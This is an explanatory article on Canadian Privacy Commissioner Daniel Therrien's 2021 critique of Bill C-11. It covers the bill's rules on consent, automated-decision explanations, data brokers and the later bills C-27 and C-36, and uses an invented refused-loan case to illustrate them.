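# The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's critique of Bill C-11 and its rules on automated decisions

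## The bill, the Commissioner and the charge that it was a step backward

Bill C-11, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2020, was a Canadian government bill to replace the federal law on how businesses handle personal information. It never passed. In May 2021, six months after its introduction, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Daniel Therrien, told a parliamentary committee that it would be "a step back overall" from the law already in force, and sent the committee dozens of proposed amendments. This was a surprising charge for him to make, since the bill would have given his own office powers that it had long lacked. The government has since tried twice more to replace the same law. (Parliament reuses bill numbers, so several unrelated Canadian bills also bear the number C-11.)

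### The law in force and its regulator

Bill C-11 would have replaced the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000, or PIPEDA. PIPEDA normally requires consent to use someone's personal information, and it limits businesses to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) investigates complaints and reports its findings, but it cannot order a company to change its conduct or fine it for refusing. Only the Federal Court can issue a binding order. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) notes that critics have for years called weak enforcement the law's biggest shortcoming.

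Bill C-11 contained two statutes. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules with a rewritten version that added, among other things, a right to an explanation of decisions that software makes or helps to make about a person. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a tribunal to hear appeals of OPC decisions and impose fines. Navdeep Bains, the innovation minister who introduced the bill, described its aims as more control for consumers, responsible innovation and strong enforcement.

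Bains introduced the bill on 17 November 2020. The House of Commons debated its principle at second reading on 24 November 2020, 26 March 2021 and 19 April 2021, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2020* (2020). No vote followed, and the bill never reached a committee. It died when the session ended on 15 August 2021 because, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the government had called an election.

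### How the submission came about

Therrien appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee on 10 May 2021 to discuss his office's spending plans and the committee's study of facial recognition, but members kept returning to Bill C-11. Openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #34 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* lists "c-11" as the meeting's "winning word". The next day Therrien sent a long written submission (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021) to the committee's chair, the Conservative MP Chris Warkentin, and copied François-Philippe Champagne, who had succeeded Bains as minister.

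The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2021) said in a news release the same day that the committee had asked for the document. But the House had not yet sent the committee the bill, so members could not move the amendments that Therrien had drafted. The document made "some 60 recommendations", according to the release, and a number of these proposed exact new wording for clauses of the CPPA. Therrien also enclosed a paper by the law professor Teresa Scassa on personal information that leaves Canada, which made its own recommendations.

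Therrien grouped his proposals under three themes: the weight the law should give to privacy rights and commercial interests; specific rights and obligations; and remedies and the OPC's role. His tone was less hostile than the charge of a step backward suggests. He called the bill "an important and concrete step toward privacy law reform", agreed that companies need more freedom to use data without asking permission each time, and wrote that amendments could reverse his verdict.

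### Four reasons, and two yardsticks

Therrien gave four reasons for calling the bill a step back. The provisions meant to give people more control over their information would give them less, chiefly because the bill dropped PIPEDA's requirement that people be likely to understand what they consent to. Companies would have more freedom to use data without consent, without a matching increase in accountability. Administrative penalties, which are fines that a regulator or tribunal can impose without a criminal trial, would not apply to breaches of the consent rules, the violations he considered most frequent and important. The OPC would get new duties and deadlines but no discretion to prioritize the most harmful practices, and a new layer of appeal would slow its cases.

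The Commissioner's more general complaint was that the bill dealt with the right problems in ways "frequently misaligned and less protective than laws of other jurisdictions". This compares the bill with foreign laws, while the charge that it was a step backward compares it with PIPEDA, Canada's existing law. A bill can fall short of European law and still improve on PIPEDA. The complaint about penalties shows this most clearly, because PIPEDA gives nobody the power to impose administrative penalties, so even a short list of punishable violations would have been an improvement. The claim that Canadians would end up with less protection than they already had rests mostly on the other complaints, which concern consent, accountability, the OPC's workload and the balance between privacy and commerce.

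### Whether privacy should outrank commerce

PIPEDA's purpose clause pairs the right of privacy with the need of organizations to collect, use and disclose personal information. Courts have held that the two must be "reconciled", and Therrien accepted this as a reasonable reading of what Parliament wrote in 2000. He objected that section 5 of Bill C-11's CPPA kept the pairing but gave more weight to organizations' needs. The new clause mentioned the economic activity that depends on personal information, but not what twenty years of data breaches, surveillance and profiling had done to people's rights.

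Therrien wanted commercial activity to take place within a framework of rights. He wrote that commerce and rights usually fit together, but "when there is a conflict, I believe rights should prevail". His example was Clearview AI, a company that copied more than three billion images from the internet without authorization and let police forces match photographs of unknown people against them. The OPC had found that this was mass surveillance and broke the law. The example is awkward, though, because the law Clearview broke was PIPEDA, which already paired privacy with business needs. It supports the narrower point that Parliament should not tilt that balance further towards business.

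The first proposed remedy was an eleven-clause preamble. It begins by calling privacy "a basic human right of every individual" and then connects it with dignity, freedom of expression, democracy and the interests of children. A preamble creates no enforceable rights, but judges use it to interpret the sections that do. Therrien particularly wanted to require judges to consider the preamble's values when deciding whether a company's purpose was "appropriate".

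Therrien also redrafted section 5 to refer to "the fundamental right of privacy" and to require that personal information be handled in a lawful, fair, proportional, transparent and accountable way. But the redraft lists the needs of organizations directly after the fundamental right and sets no priority between them. Scassa, whom the OPC had earlier commissioned to study the question, was clear that a rights-based law would still involve balancing but would give privacy its proper weight. The amendments were therefore milder than the principle Therrien used to defend them, since rights would have prevailed only if judges read the word "fundamental", together with the preamble, as giving rights priority.

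Section 12 is where the difference would have shown up in actual cases. It allowed an organization to handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and it listed five factors for deciding:

- how sensitive the information is
- whether the purposes represent legitimate business needs
- how well the collection, use or disclosure meets those needs
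- whether less intrusive means exist "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits"
- whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits, in light of anything the organization has done to soften the effect

The OPC objected to some of the factors in section 12 and to the list being closed. The Federal Court had called for a flexible assessment of why, how, when and where an organization collects information. Section 12 would instead make judges consider a fixed set of factors, including some irrelevant to the case, and leave out others that mattered. Therrien proposed adding "any other relevant factor(s)" to the list. He also proposed assessing how a company uses data as well as its purpose, as courts already did under PIPEDA.

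Therrien thought two of the factors favoured business. He found it "plainly inappropriate" that slightly higher costs might justify a more intrusive method, and he would have struck out the words about comparable cost and benefits. A shop, for example, might be able to count its customers either with cameras that recognize faces or with a door sensor that costs slightly more. On his reading, the shop could cite the sensor's price to justify the cameras. That may be too pessimistic, since "comparable" does not mean "equal" and a judge could easily disregard a small difference. The fifth factor was more one-sided. It listed what a company had done to reduce the harm as something for judges to consider, but not circumstances that made the harm worse. Therrien would have deleted the reference to mitigation and had judges weigh the benefits against the loss of "privacy or other fundamental rights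 and interests", so that discrimination, for instance, would count too.

The same theme covered the scope of the law. Therrien asked Parliament to state that personal information includes inferences, such as an algorithm's estimate of a person's political leanings or financial class. Some companies maintain that inferences are products they created and own. He also asked for a definition of sensitive information and for wording to keep the commercial activities of charities and professional associations under the law. He wanted the law to cover federal political parties too, because they collect large amounts of data about voters. In an OPC survey a decade earlier, 92% of Canadians supported some privacy regulation of parties.

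The evidence for the claim that strong rights would help the economy is thin. The submission cites polls on distrust, a statement by Australia's privacy regulator and remarks by Microsoft and Apple executives. None of these measures how a rights-based law affects investment or innovation.

### The constitutional objection

Some critics of the preamble argued that Parliament had no authority to recast the federal private-sector privacy law as a law about human rights. Canada's constitution gives the provinces power over property and civil rights, which covers most dealings between people and businesses. The federal law rests instead on Parliament's power over trade and commerce, and the critics argued that the recast law would fall outside that power.

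Therrien replied that courts classify a law by its "pith and substance", meaning its dominant purpose and effect. A law that is mainly about trade may also protect privacy and call it a human right. His draft of section 5 accordingly gave the law a commercial aim, to "promote confidence and therefore the sustainability of information-based commerce", and referred to data that crosses provincial and international borders. He added that his amendments kept to a structure Parliament had already approved in PIPEDA.

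Therrien returned to the subject on 26 May 2021 in a speech to privacy professionals, *The future of privacy law reform in Canada* (Therrien, 2021). He argued that a preamble would make the law safer. The Supreme Court, he said, had found the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act harder to classify because it lacked one, and had more recently treated a preamble as useful evidence of purpose in its decision on the federal carbon-pricing law.

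The main argument, that a trade law is still a trade law if it also protects something else, seems right. The two precedents give it less support, because neither settles how far the trade power reaches. The Court upheld the genetic discrimination law under Parliament's power over criminal law and the carbon-pricing law under its power over matters of national concern. A preamble can also count against a law if it points to the wrong purpose. In the OPC's draft, the clause that names the support of electronic commerce as the law's objective is the eighth of eleven, and the clauses before it are mostly about rights and the risks to them.

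### Reactions in May and June 2021

Before Therrien made his case, a government member called the bill "a major step forward" in a second-reading speech that openparliament.ca reproduces. The member argued that the bill kept PIPEDA's flexible principles, would spare people long contracts that nobody reads by reserving consent for choices that matter, and would reduce paperwork for small and medium-sized firms. The speech also supports one of Therrien's complaints. He found it odd that ministers presented a privacy bill in terms of "certainty" and "flexibility" for business and "checks and balances" on the regulator, and the member ended by boasting that the government had "made innovation and economic growth a top priority".

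At the committee on 10 May, the Liberal MP Patricia Lattanzio took Therrien's evidence to mean that Parliament would constantly have to balance individual rights, public confidence and economic growth, which is close to the view he was arguing against. Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois called the bill "incomplete or ill-considered" and suggested that the government could have avoided many of its defects by involving the Commissioner from the start. Therrien agreed that his office "would have liked to be more involved", but declined Fortin's suggestion that departments should need his approval before proposing a law.

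By the time of his speech on 26 May, Therrien no longer expected the bill to pass before the summer recess, and he doubted that it would return in the same form. He said that Quebec's Bill 64, a privacy reform then before the provincial legislature, would make a "significantly better" law. He also disputed the argument that Bill C-11 suited a country with many small firms and a need to innovate. He said that small firms manage under stricter laws in the United Kingdom and Australia, and that Germany and South Korea are leaders in innovation with strong privacy laws. These comparisons show that strong privacy laws are compatible with innovation, though not that they promote it. His opponents had produced no evidence that such laws hurt innovation, and he asked them for some.

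Therrien said he was still optimistic that the government would improve the bill. The government never had to reply to him in debate, because the House did not take up the bill again after 19 April. Therrien kept his post after the criticism. The Parliament of Canada lists an article by the lawyer David Young, titled "Privacy commissioner reappointed after critique of Bill C-11", in its further reading on the bill.

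### The two later bills

The government tried again in June 2022 with Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. It contained a revised CPPA, the tribunal again, and a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. A committee studied the bill, but it died in January 2025 when the government prorogued Parliament, ending the session (DLA Piper, 2026). As introduced, its purpose clause still referred to a "right of privacy" without calling it fundamental. The bill added a preamble that described the protection of privacy interests as essential to autonomy, dignity and the enjoyment of fundamental rights. In 2023 Champagne offered to write a fundamental right to privacy into the text.

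Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) calls it the third attempt in six years. It would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act in place of PIPEDA's privacy rules, leave out the artificial intelligence statute, and give enforcement to a new commission. It would also "recognize privacy as a fundamental right", according to Gowling WLG's *Timeline of developments* (2026). The government has now adopted Therrien's 2021 position on this point, and it evidently no longer regards the trade and commerce power as an obstacle.

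Bill C-36 was waiting at second reading over the summer, with no debate yet held, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). It was still pending when members returned in September, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*. The same session of Parliament was still under way in December, when the House of Commons of Canada published its *Order Paper and Notice Paper No. 180* (2026), so neither an election nor a prorogation had ended this bill as they had the other two.

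## Explaining and contesting automated decisions

PIPEDA has no rules specific to automated decisions, though its general rules on consent, accuracy and access probably apply to them, according to *Using privacy laws to regulate automated decision making*, by Barry Sookman, Adam Goldenberg and Charles Morgan of McCarthy Tétrault. Bill C-11 would have added specific rules, so Therrien's charge that the bill was a step backward fits this part least well. He found the new provisions encouraging but complained that they would give people too little information and no way to challenge a decision they thought wrong.

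### What the bill required

In Bill C-11, the CPPA defined an "automated decision system" as "any technology that assists or replaces the judgement ...". The techniques it listed were "rules-based systems, regression analysis, predictive analytics, machine learning, deep learning and neural nets". The wording came from a directive on the federal government's own use of such systems. The word "assists" makes the definition very wide. It covers a bank's program that refuses loans by itself and one that only scores applications for a loan officer, who then decides.

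The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had asked for this breadth. Its *A Regulatory Framework for AI* (2020), published in the same month as the bill, advised against limiting the rules to decisions that a machine makes "solely" or "exclusively". A company could escape such rules by adding a human in name only.

Section 62(2)(c) required companies to give the public "a general account" of how they used automated decision systems for any predictions, recommendations or decisions that "could have significant impacts" on the people concerned. Under section 63(3), a company that had used an automated decision system on someone had to give that person, on request, "an explanation of the prediction, recommendation or decision" and say how it had obtained the personal information behind the result. Section 63(3) was not limited to significant impacts, so people could in principle demand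 an explanation of a trivial prediction as well as of a refused mortgage. In the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-11*, Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2020) described the two sections together as "a right to explanation".

### Whether people would have learned the reasons

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) held that an explanation should let people understand a decision well enough to use their other rights, such as the right to correct false information. For that, they need to know which information mattered and how it led to the result, but the OPC read section 63(3) as giving them only the result and the source of the information. If a system rejected someone because of a mistake in the data, that person could not find the mistake to correct it.

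This reading is narrower than the words require. Section 63(3) would have entitled people to an explanation of the decision itself, as well as of where the data came from. Someone refused by a bank already knows the result, so a letter repeating it would explain nothing. McCarthy Tétrault's lawyers, who criticized the provision, took it to mean that people could learn why a system had made a decision and how it had used their information. Bains gave a third version when he opened the second-reading debate. According to the House of Commons of Canada's record, he summed up the right as two questions: "How is the data collected and how is the data used?" His version includes more than the OPC found in the text, but not the reason for the decision. Sookman (2022), writing alone in *CPPA problems and criticisms automated decision making*, later also took Bill C-11's explanation to be about how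 a company used personal information.

A better version of the OPC's complaint is that the bill set no standard for an explanation, and the disagreement among informed readers over what one sentence meant supports this. A company could have sent two vague lines and called them an explanation. The person would have had to wait for the OPC or a court to decide whether that was enough.

### What the OPC proposed

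Recommendation 27 would have set a standard for explanations, requiring them to let people understand "the nature of the decision", "the relevant personal information relied upon", and "the rules that define the processing and the decision's principal characteristics". Most of this wording comes from Ignacio Cofone, a McGill University law professor whom the OPC had commissioned to advise it on artificial intelligence. Cofone's definition, which the OPC endorsed in 2020, would let a company explain either the elements of the decision or the rules behind it. Recommendation 27 replaces the "or" with "and", so a company would have to explain both. However, it does not expressly require the reason for the particular decision. A company could state its rules and list the information it used without explaining how they led to the decision.

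Companies may regard their rules as trade secrets. The OPC accepted that they might have to omit "some (perhaps substantial) information", but insisted that a meaningful explanation of some kind is always possible. Where a trade secret ruled out the full version, the company would have to disclose at least:

- the type of personal information it collected or used
- why the information is relevant
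- the information's likely impact on the individual

The OPC based this list on suggestions from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. The recommendation does not specify who would judge whether a trade secret prevented an explanation. In practice the company would have decided, at least until somebody complained, and the fallback could easily have become the usual answer.

The OPC recommended that the CPPA include a right to contest automated decisions (Recommendation 28). It wanted people to be able to seek human intervention when a system relied on inaccurate data, reflected bias or reached a result that a human would think inappropriate. Bill C-11 already let people withdraw their consent, but the OPC considered this a poor substitute because it is all or nothing. A right to contest would let people try to have a decision changed without giving up the service. Withdrawal is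 also no help when a company has used an exception to consent, because there is no consent to withdraw. The OPC did not draft a clause for this right, so it left open how fast a company must respond and whether the company must give reasons for standing by its decision.

Two other recommendations would have made these rights easier to use. The first, Recommendation 7, would have counted inferences as personal information, and automated decisions often depend on inferences. *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report* (Cofone, 2020) paired this proposal with an explicit right to correct inaccurate inferences. The OPC thought the law already tended to support treating inferences as personal information, and had itself found that credit scores are personal information, but it wanted to settle the question.

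Recommendation 21 included a duty to keep traceable records of the personal information that goes into an automated decision. The OPC had found that some companies "paper over" their obligations with policies and keep no evidence of what they actually do. Without records, a company might be unable to explain an old decision, and the regulator could not check any explanation the company gave. Ontario had recently imposed a similar duty for electronic health records.

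### A refused loan

An invented case shows how much the differences matter. Nadia, a self-employed translator who earns $68,000 a year, applies online for a $15,000 loan. The lender's software ignores her stated income and estimates that she earns $31,000, based on her postal code and card-spending data the lender bought from a broker. It refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 15% of income. Nadia's repayments of $5,600 a year would be only 8% of her actual income, but they would be 18% of the estimate, so the software refuses her.

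Under Bill C-11 as the OPC read it, the lender could tell Nadia that the system had rated her a poor risk, using data from her application and from a broker. She would not learn of the $31,000 estimate from that answer. On a more generous reading of the bill, she would learn that the system had judged her income too low, which would at least give her something to dispute. She might also use section 63(1), which let people see the personal information a company held about them, but the lender could reply that the estimate was its own product and not her information.

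Recommendation 27 would require the lender to disclose both the estimate and the 15% rule, and Nadia would spot the mistake at once. Recommendation 7 would stop the lender from arguing that the estimate was not about her. The example favours the OPC's position, though, because the rule is so simple. A neural network with hundreds of inputs might have no rule that anyone could state in a sentence.

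Suppose instead that the 15% rule and the method of estimating income were trade secrets. Under the fallback, Nadia would learn that the lender had used an estimate of her income, that income matters because it indicates whether she can repay, and that a low estimate makes refusal more likely. She would have reason to suspect the estimate, but would not know it was wrong. A right to contest would help her most in this case, because she could send her tax assessment to a member of staff and ask for a fresh decision without seeing the formula. If she withdrew her consent instead, the lender would stop processing her data and her application would end.

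### European and Quebec rules

The OPC pointed to the GDPR and Quebec's Bill 64 as models. Both were stronger than Bill C-11 on explanation and review, but they covered fewer decisions.

| | Bill C-11 | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Quebec's Bill 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Predictions, recommendations and decisions that software makes or assists | Decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions "based exclusively on" automated processing |
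| What people can learn | An explanation of the decision, and how the company obtained the data | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences | The personal information used, and the reasons, principal factors and parameters |
| Human review | None | Human intervention, and a chance to give one's view and contest the decision | A chance to submit observations to an employee who can review the decision |

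Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions unless a contract requires them, the law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. The rights to human review in the table apply to the contract and consent cases. Quebec has no such prohibition, but a company there must tell people that a decision is fully automated at or before the time it is made. Bill C-11 required only the general account in section 62(2)(c), so Nadia might never have known she had anything to ask about.

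Lawyers disagreed about how much Article 15 of the GDPR requires. Sookman relied on guidance from European regulators, who thought it enough to describe the factors a system considers and their weight "on an aggregate level". The United Kingdom's regulator thought people could also obtain an explanation of the actual decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice favoured the broader view in a case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, holding that people are entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

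The law firm Blakes reported that Quebec's legislature adopted Bill 64 on 21 September 2021, and another firm, Torys (2022), wrote that the bill's rules on automated decisions were due to take effect two years later. A company operating across Canada would therefore have had to build a review process for its Quebec customers anyway. This weakens any cost-based argument against adding a similar right to the federal law, at least for fully automated decisions.

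### The case against using privacy law

McCarthy Tétrault's lawyers acknowledged that transparency can build trust and expose discriminatory decisions. Their main objection was that privacy law is the wrong instrument, because it protects reasonable expectations of privacy, while the automated-decision rules are aimed at bias and inaccuracy. Other laws already deal with those harms, whether or not software is involved. Human rights law prohibits discrimination, consumer law prohibits deception, and provincial statutes such as Ontario's Consumer Reporting Act govern credit reports. A second set of rules, they argued, would duplicate compliance work and enforcement, with some of the enforcement done by a privacy regulator that has little expertise in those fields. It would also raise the question of whether Parliament was intruding on provincial powers.

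The argument is weak on accuracy because accuracy has been one of PIPEDA's own principles from the start. It is stronger on bias, but people can hardly bring a discrimination complaint about a refusal without knowing the reasons for it, so they would often need an explanation before they could use the other laws.

The objection to the bill's breadth is harder to answer. Section 63(3) applied to tools that only assist human decision-makers, however minor the decision, and was not expressly limited to decisions that use personal information. Companies have used simple scoring tools for decades without having to explain them, and under the bill they would still not have had to explain the same decision if an employee had made it by hand. The article's examples of harmless automation include film recommendations and autocorrect. Not all of these would count as predictions or decisions "about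 the individual", but a film service's prediction of someone's taste probably would.

The lawyers also doubted that explanations would work. Even experts struggle to account for the results of some "black box" systems, and a simplified explanation could confuse people or give them misplaced confidence. Disclosure might also compromise security or trade secrets. The lawyers suggested a separate law on artificial intelligence, voluntary standards or better enforcement of existing law. The OPC's claim that a meaningful explanation is always possible was about trade secrets, so it does not really answer the objection about black boxes, where a company may be willing to explain its system but unable to. A right to contest avoids much of this difficulty, because a human reviewer can reconsider an application without knowing how the system reached its decision.

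### From Bill C-27 to Bill C-36

Bill C-27 was a compromise between the two sides. It limited the right to an explanation to predictions, recommendations and decisions "that could have a significant impact" on the person, which excluded trivial cases. It also specified what an explanation must contain: the type of personal information used, its source, and "the reasons or principal factors" that led to the result. Requiring reasons went further than Recommendation 27, which never mentioned them. But the bill fell short of the recommendation by letting a company name the type of information without giving the information itself, so Nadia would have learned that an income estimate counted against her, but not what the estimate was.

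Sookman thought the new version was worse than the old one. The definition now ended with "or other technique", which he feared would cover even a twenty-year-old spreadsheet formula. He argued that the duty to give reasons had nothing to do with privacy and would favour large firms that could afford to build explainable systems. He proposed covering only systems without meaningful human oversight, adopting the GDPR's threshold of "legal or similarly significant effects", and protecting trade secrets.

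The Commissioner also wrote that the CPPA had no safeguard for trade secrets, which is not quite right. Fasken's comparison of the two bills shows that section 70 let a company refuse access to personal information if that would reveal confidential commercial information. But an explanation of an automated decision is not obviously the same as access to personal information, so he had reason to want clearer wording.

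In its 2023 submission on Bill C-27, the OPC, by then led by Philippe Dufresne, asked Parliament to make companies explain, on request, all predictions, recommendations, decisions and profiling that involve automated decision systems. The bill also lacked a right to contest automated decisions. The Bloc Québécois MP Sébastien Lemire raised this with witnesses in committee, contrasting the bill with Quebec's law (openparliament.ca). One witness, Sara Eve Levac, recommended that companies have to tell people when a decision is automated and that a human be able to review it. She cited media reports of people who could not get credit because of errors in their data (openparliament.ca).

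Bill C-36 keeps the wide definition and the required contents of an explanation. It adopts Recommendation 7 by adding "information that is inferred about the individual" to the definition of personal information. It also follows Sookman and the GDPR by replacing "significant impact" with "a legal or similarly significant effect", for the public account in section 62(2)(c) and for individual explanations. A refused loan should still qualify, since the GDPR's recitals give the refusal of an online credit application as an example.

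The third change is a version of the right to contest. Section 63(6) requires a company to let people make written representations to an employee "who is able to review" the prediction, recommendation or decision. This resembles Quebec's rule more than the GDPR's. The section does not expressly require the employee to reconsider the decision or to reply. Sections 62 and 63 also do not require companies to tell applicants at the time that software was involved, or to log how a system reached its result.

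Nadia would be much better off under Bill C-36 than under Bill C-11. The lender would have to tell her that estimated income was a principal factor, and she could ask to see the estimate as her own personal information. But section 70 still lets a company withhold personal information that would reveal confidential commercial information, and the duty to correct errors in section 71 applies only once a person "has been given access". If the lender could establish that the $31,000 figure would reveal its method, it could refuse to show her the figure, and she could not use section 71 to have it corrected. She could still send her tax assessment to the employee under section 63(6).

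## Consent and the uses of data allowed without it

In the invented loan case, the lender bought Nadia's card-spending data from a broker she had never dealt with. The rules about consent largely determine whether companies may trade in such data. Therrien thought Bill C-11 weakened consent where it was still required and made the exceptions too broad.

### What people must understand

Since 2015, section 6.1 of PIPEDA has made consent valid only if it is reasonable to expect that the people a company deals with "would understand the nature, purpose and consequences" of what they agree to. Section 15(3) of Bill C-11's CPPA replaced this test with a list. A company would have had to tell people, in plain language:

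- its purposes
- the way it would collect, use or disclose the information
- any reasonably foreseeable consequences
- the specific type of information involved
- the names or types of third parties that might receive it

The list resembles guidelines that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada issued in 2018 with its counterparts in Alberta and British Columbia. But in the guidelines, the regulators also told companies to give enough detail for people "to meaningfully understand what they are consenting to", and Bill C-11 left this out.

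Kirsten Thompson of the law firm Dentons saw an advantage in the change, writing in *CPPA* (2021) that a fixed list would remove PIPEDA's "interpretative ambiguity". A list is easier to enforce, because a regulator can see at once whether a notice names the recipients of the data but may have to argue about whether readers would understand it. But a company could cover all five items, in simple words, near the end of a forty-page document. The OPC noted that section 15(3) did not address format, which matters particularly to people who use screen readers and to some minors. Recommendation 11 would have kept the list, restored the understanding test and required "an intelligible and easily accessible format". The understanding test was already law, so its removal is some of the best evidence for the charge that the bill was a step backward.

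### Vague purposes and implied consent

The OPC also thought Bill C-11 would let companies describe their purposes more vaguely than they could under PIPEDA. The bill dropped PIPEDA's reference to "explicitly specified, and legitimate purposes", so a company might seek consent for something as "vague and mysterious" as "improving your consumer experience". Recommendation 6 would have let companies collect only what they needed for "specific, explicit, and legitimate" purposes, wording close to the GDPR's.

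This overstates what PIPEDA requires. In the Department of Justice Canada's published text, the phrase is in clause 4.3.3, which bars companies from requiring buyers to consent to more than those purposes need. It is not a general rule about how to state a purpose. Bill C-11 also made that rule stricter, as Thompson pointed out, by letting companies require consent only to what is necessary to provide the product. Clause 4.3.2 supports the OPC's argument better, because it requires companies to state their purposes so that a person "can reasonably understand how the information will be used or disclosed". "Improving your consumer experience" would fail that requirement, which the bill's consent rules left out.

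Section 15(4) made express consent the rule, which the OPC welcomed. But a company could rely on implied consent, such as a customer's failure to opt out, if it "establishes" that this is appropriate given the sensitivity of the information and the person's reasonable expectations. "Establishes" can mean "proves" or "decides". Thompson read it as "proves" and wrote that a company would have to "demonstrate" that implied consent was appropriate. The OPC read it as "decides", noting that the French version used *conclure*, to conclude, and feared that courts would defer to the company's opinion. Recommendation 12 would have deleted the words "the organization establishes that", so that companies would still decide first but the regulator and the courts could freely disagree. The French and English versions of a federal law have equal authority, so the worry was reasonable. The deletion had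 a small drawback, though, because on Thompson's reading the word "establishes" put the burden of proof on the company.

### Business activities without consent

Therrien wrote that privacy "cannot hinge on consent alone", because nobody can realistically assess every use of their data and companies can use consent to legitimize plainly unreasonable practices. Companies also often cannot foresee how they will use data when they collect it. He therefore supported new exceptions to consent in principle and found several of the bill's exceptions reasonable.

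Most of the bill's exceptions to consent came from PIPEDA, according to Charland and colleagues. Section 18, on business activities, was new. It let a company collect or use personal information without the individual's knowledge or consent for listed activities, on two conditions. A reasonable person would have to expect the collection or use, and the company could not be trying to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. Thompson thought the second condition would probably exclude targeted advertising and recommendations, so companies would still need consent for them.

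Three of the listed activities caused little dispute: delivering a product the person had requested, securing a network and keeping products safe. The OPC objected to the other two. Paragraph 18(2)(b) covered due diligence "to prevent or reduce the organization's commercial risk". The OPC pointed out that any possible loss of revenue is a commercial risk, so the paragraph had no obvious limit. In Recommendation 13, it asked Parliament to narrow the paragraph and suggested the risk of non-payment as one possible meaning. Even that version might have covered Nadia's lender, which bought her data to judge whether she would repay. Her best reply would have been that a reasonable person does not expect a lender to buy records of their card spending.

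### Data brokers and search engines

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) was more worried about paragraph 18(2)(e), an exception that applied where obtaining consent would be "impracticable" because the company had no direct relationship with the person. Other exceptions serve a purpose that might justify them, such as preventing fraud, but the OPC argued that this one rested only on the difficulty of asking for consent and would make the rule of consent "completely hollow".

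The OPC's main example was data brokers, companies that gather and sell information about people who are usually not their customers. Suppose the broker in Nadia's case keeps files on five million people. It could use paragraph 18(2)(e) because it has no direct relationship with them and cannot easily contact them all for consent. The shop where she buys groceries could not, because it deals with her directly. The broker would therefore have had more freedom than the shop, even though Nadia knew less about it. Because section 18 waived knowledge as well as consent, she might never have learned that the broker had a file on her.

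The two general conditions would have given her some protection. A broker that built profiles to steer people's purchases would probably have failed the second. A file for estimating incomes might have passed, because lenders use it to judge people, not to influence them. Her case would then have depended on the first condition, which was what a reasonable person would expect. The OPC thought people could learn almost nothing from this standard about what an unknown company might do. The condition could also weaken over time, since people come to expect a practice as it becomes common.

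When it discussed brokers, the OPC overlooked another limit of section 18, which covered collection and use but not disclosure. Brokers make their money by disclosing data. Nadia's broker could have compiled her file without consent, but would have needed her consent or some other exception to sell it to the lender. The broker might have tried to avoid this by selling only an income estimate and claiming that the estimate was its own product, but Recommendation 7 would have ruled out that argument.

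When the OPC considered search engines, which it thought the government partly had in mind, it noticed that paragraph 18(2)(e) did not cover disclosure. A search engine collects and uses personal information when it crawls and indexes web pages, and discloses it when it displays results. The paragraph would therefore have let a search engine index personal information without consent, but not display it in results.

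### An exception for legitimate interests

Recommendation 14 was to repeal paragraph 18(2)(e) and replace it in one of two ways. Parliament could write narrow exceptions for specific activities, such as running a search engine, or it could create a general exception for "legitimate commercial interests". The general exception would cover reasonable uses that nobody had foreseen, so it might have permitted more than the paragraph it replaced. The difference is that a company would have to name its purpose and justify it. The OPC would accept this only with four safeguards:

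- a law based on privacy as a human right
- a privacy impact assessment, which is a study of the risks to people's privacy
- a balancing test like the GDPR's, to decide whether the person's interests and rights override the company's interests
- proactive audits by the OPC

Nadia's broker would have had to explain why its interest in selling income estimates outweighed her interest in not losing a loan because of an inaccurate estimate. Companies tend to give their own interests too much weight, so the OPC wanted to be able to check these explanations without waiting for a complaint.

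### Public benefit and public information

Section 39 let companies disclose information for "socially beneficial" purposes such as health, infrastructure and environmental protection. They first had to de-identify it (alter it so that it no longer identified anyone), and they could give it only to certain recipients, including governments, hospitals and universities. The OPC supported this, but its Recommendation 15 would also have required a written request and a contract forbidding the recipient to re-identify people, because the OPC doubted that the bill's offence of re-identification would apply to recipients. The recommendation would also have stopped the government from using regulations to add purposes that served only private profit.

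Section 51 allowed companies to use publicly available information of types listed in regulations. When the OPC investigated Clearview AI, the company argued that the photographs it copied were publicly available and that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. The OPC answered that nobody who posts a picture on social media expects it to end up in a facial recognition database. Recommendation 16 would have limited section 51 to information in which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy. This was a precaution in case future regulations listed more types of information, since section 51 kept PIPEDA's approach and the OPC had already ruled against Clearview under PIPEDA. Clearview might also have tried to rely on paragraph 18(2)(e), because it had no direct relationship with the people in its photographs, but the condition about reasonable expectations would probably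 have stopped it.

### Accountability in return for permission

When a company asks for consent, people at least learn that it wants to use their data. If it does not have to ask, they may not know enough to complain, so the OPC argued that the company should have to answer to the regulator instead. Therrien wrote that even industry representatives agreed that "greater permission to use data should come with greater accountability". He found little such accountability in the bill, which also exempted breaches of the consent rules from administrative penalties.

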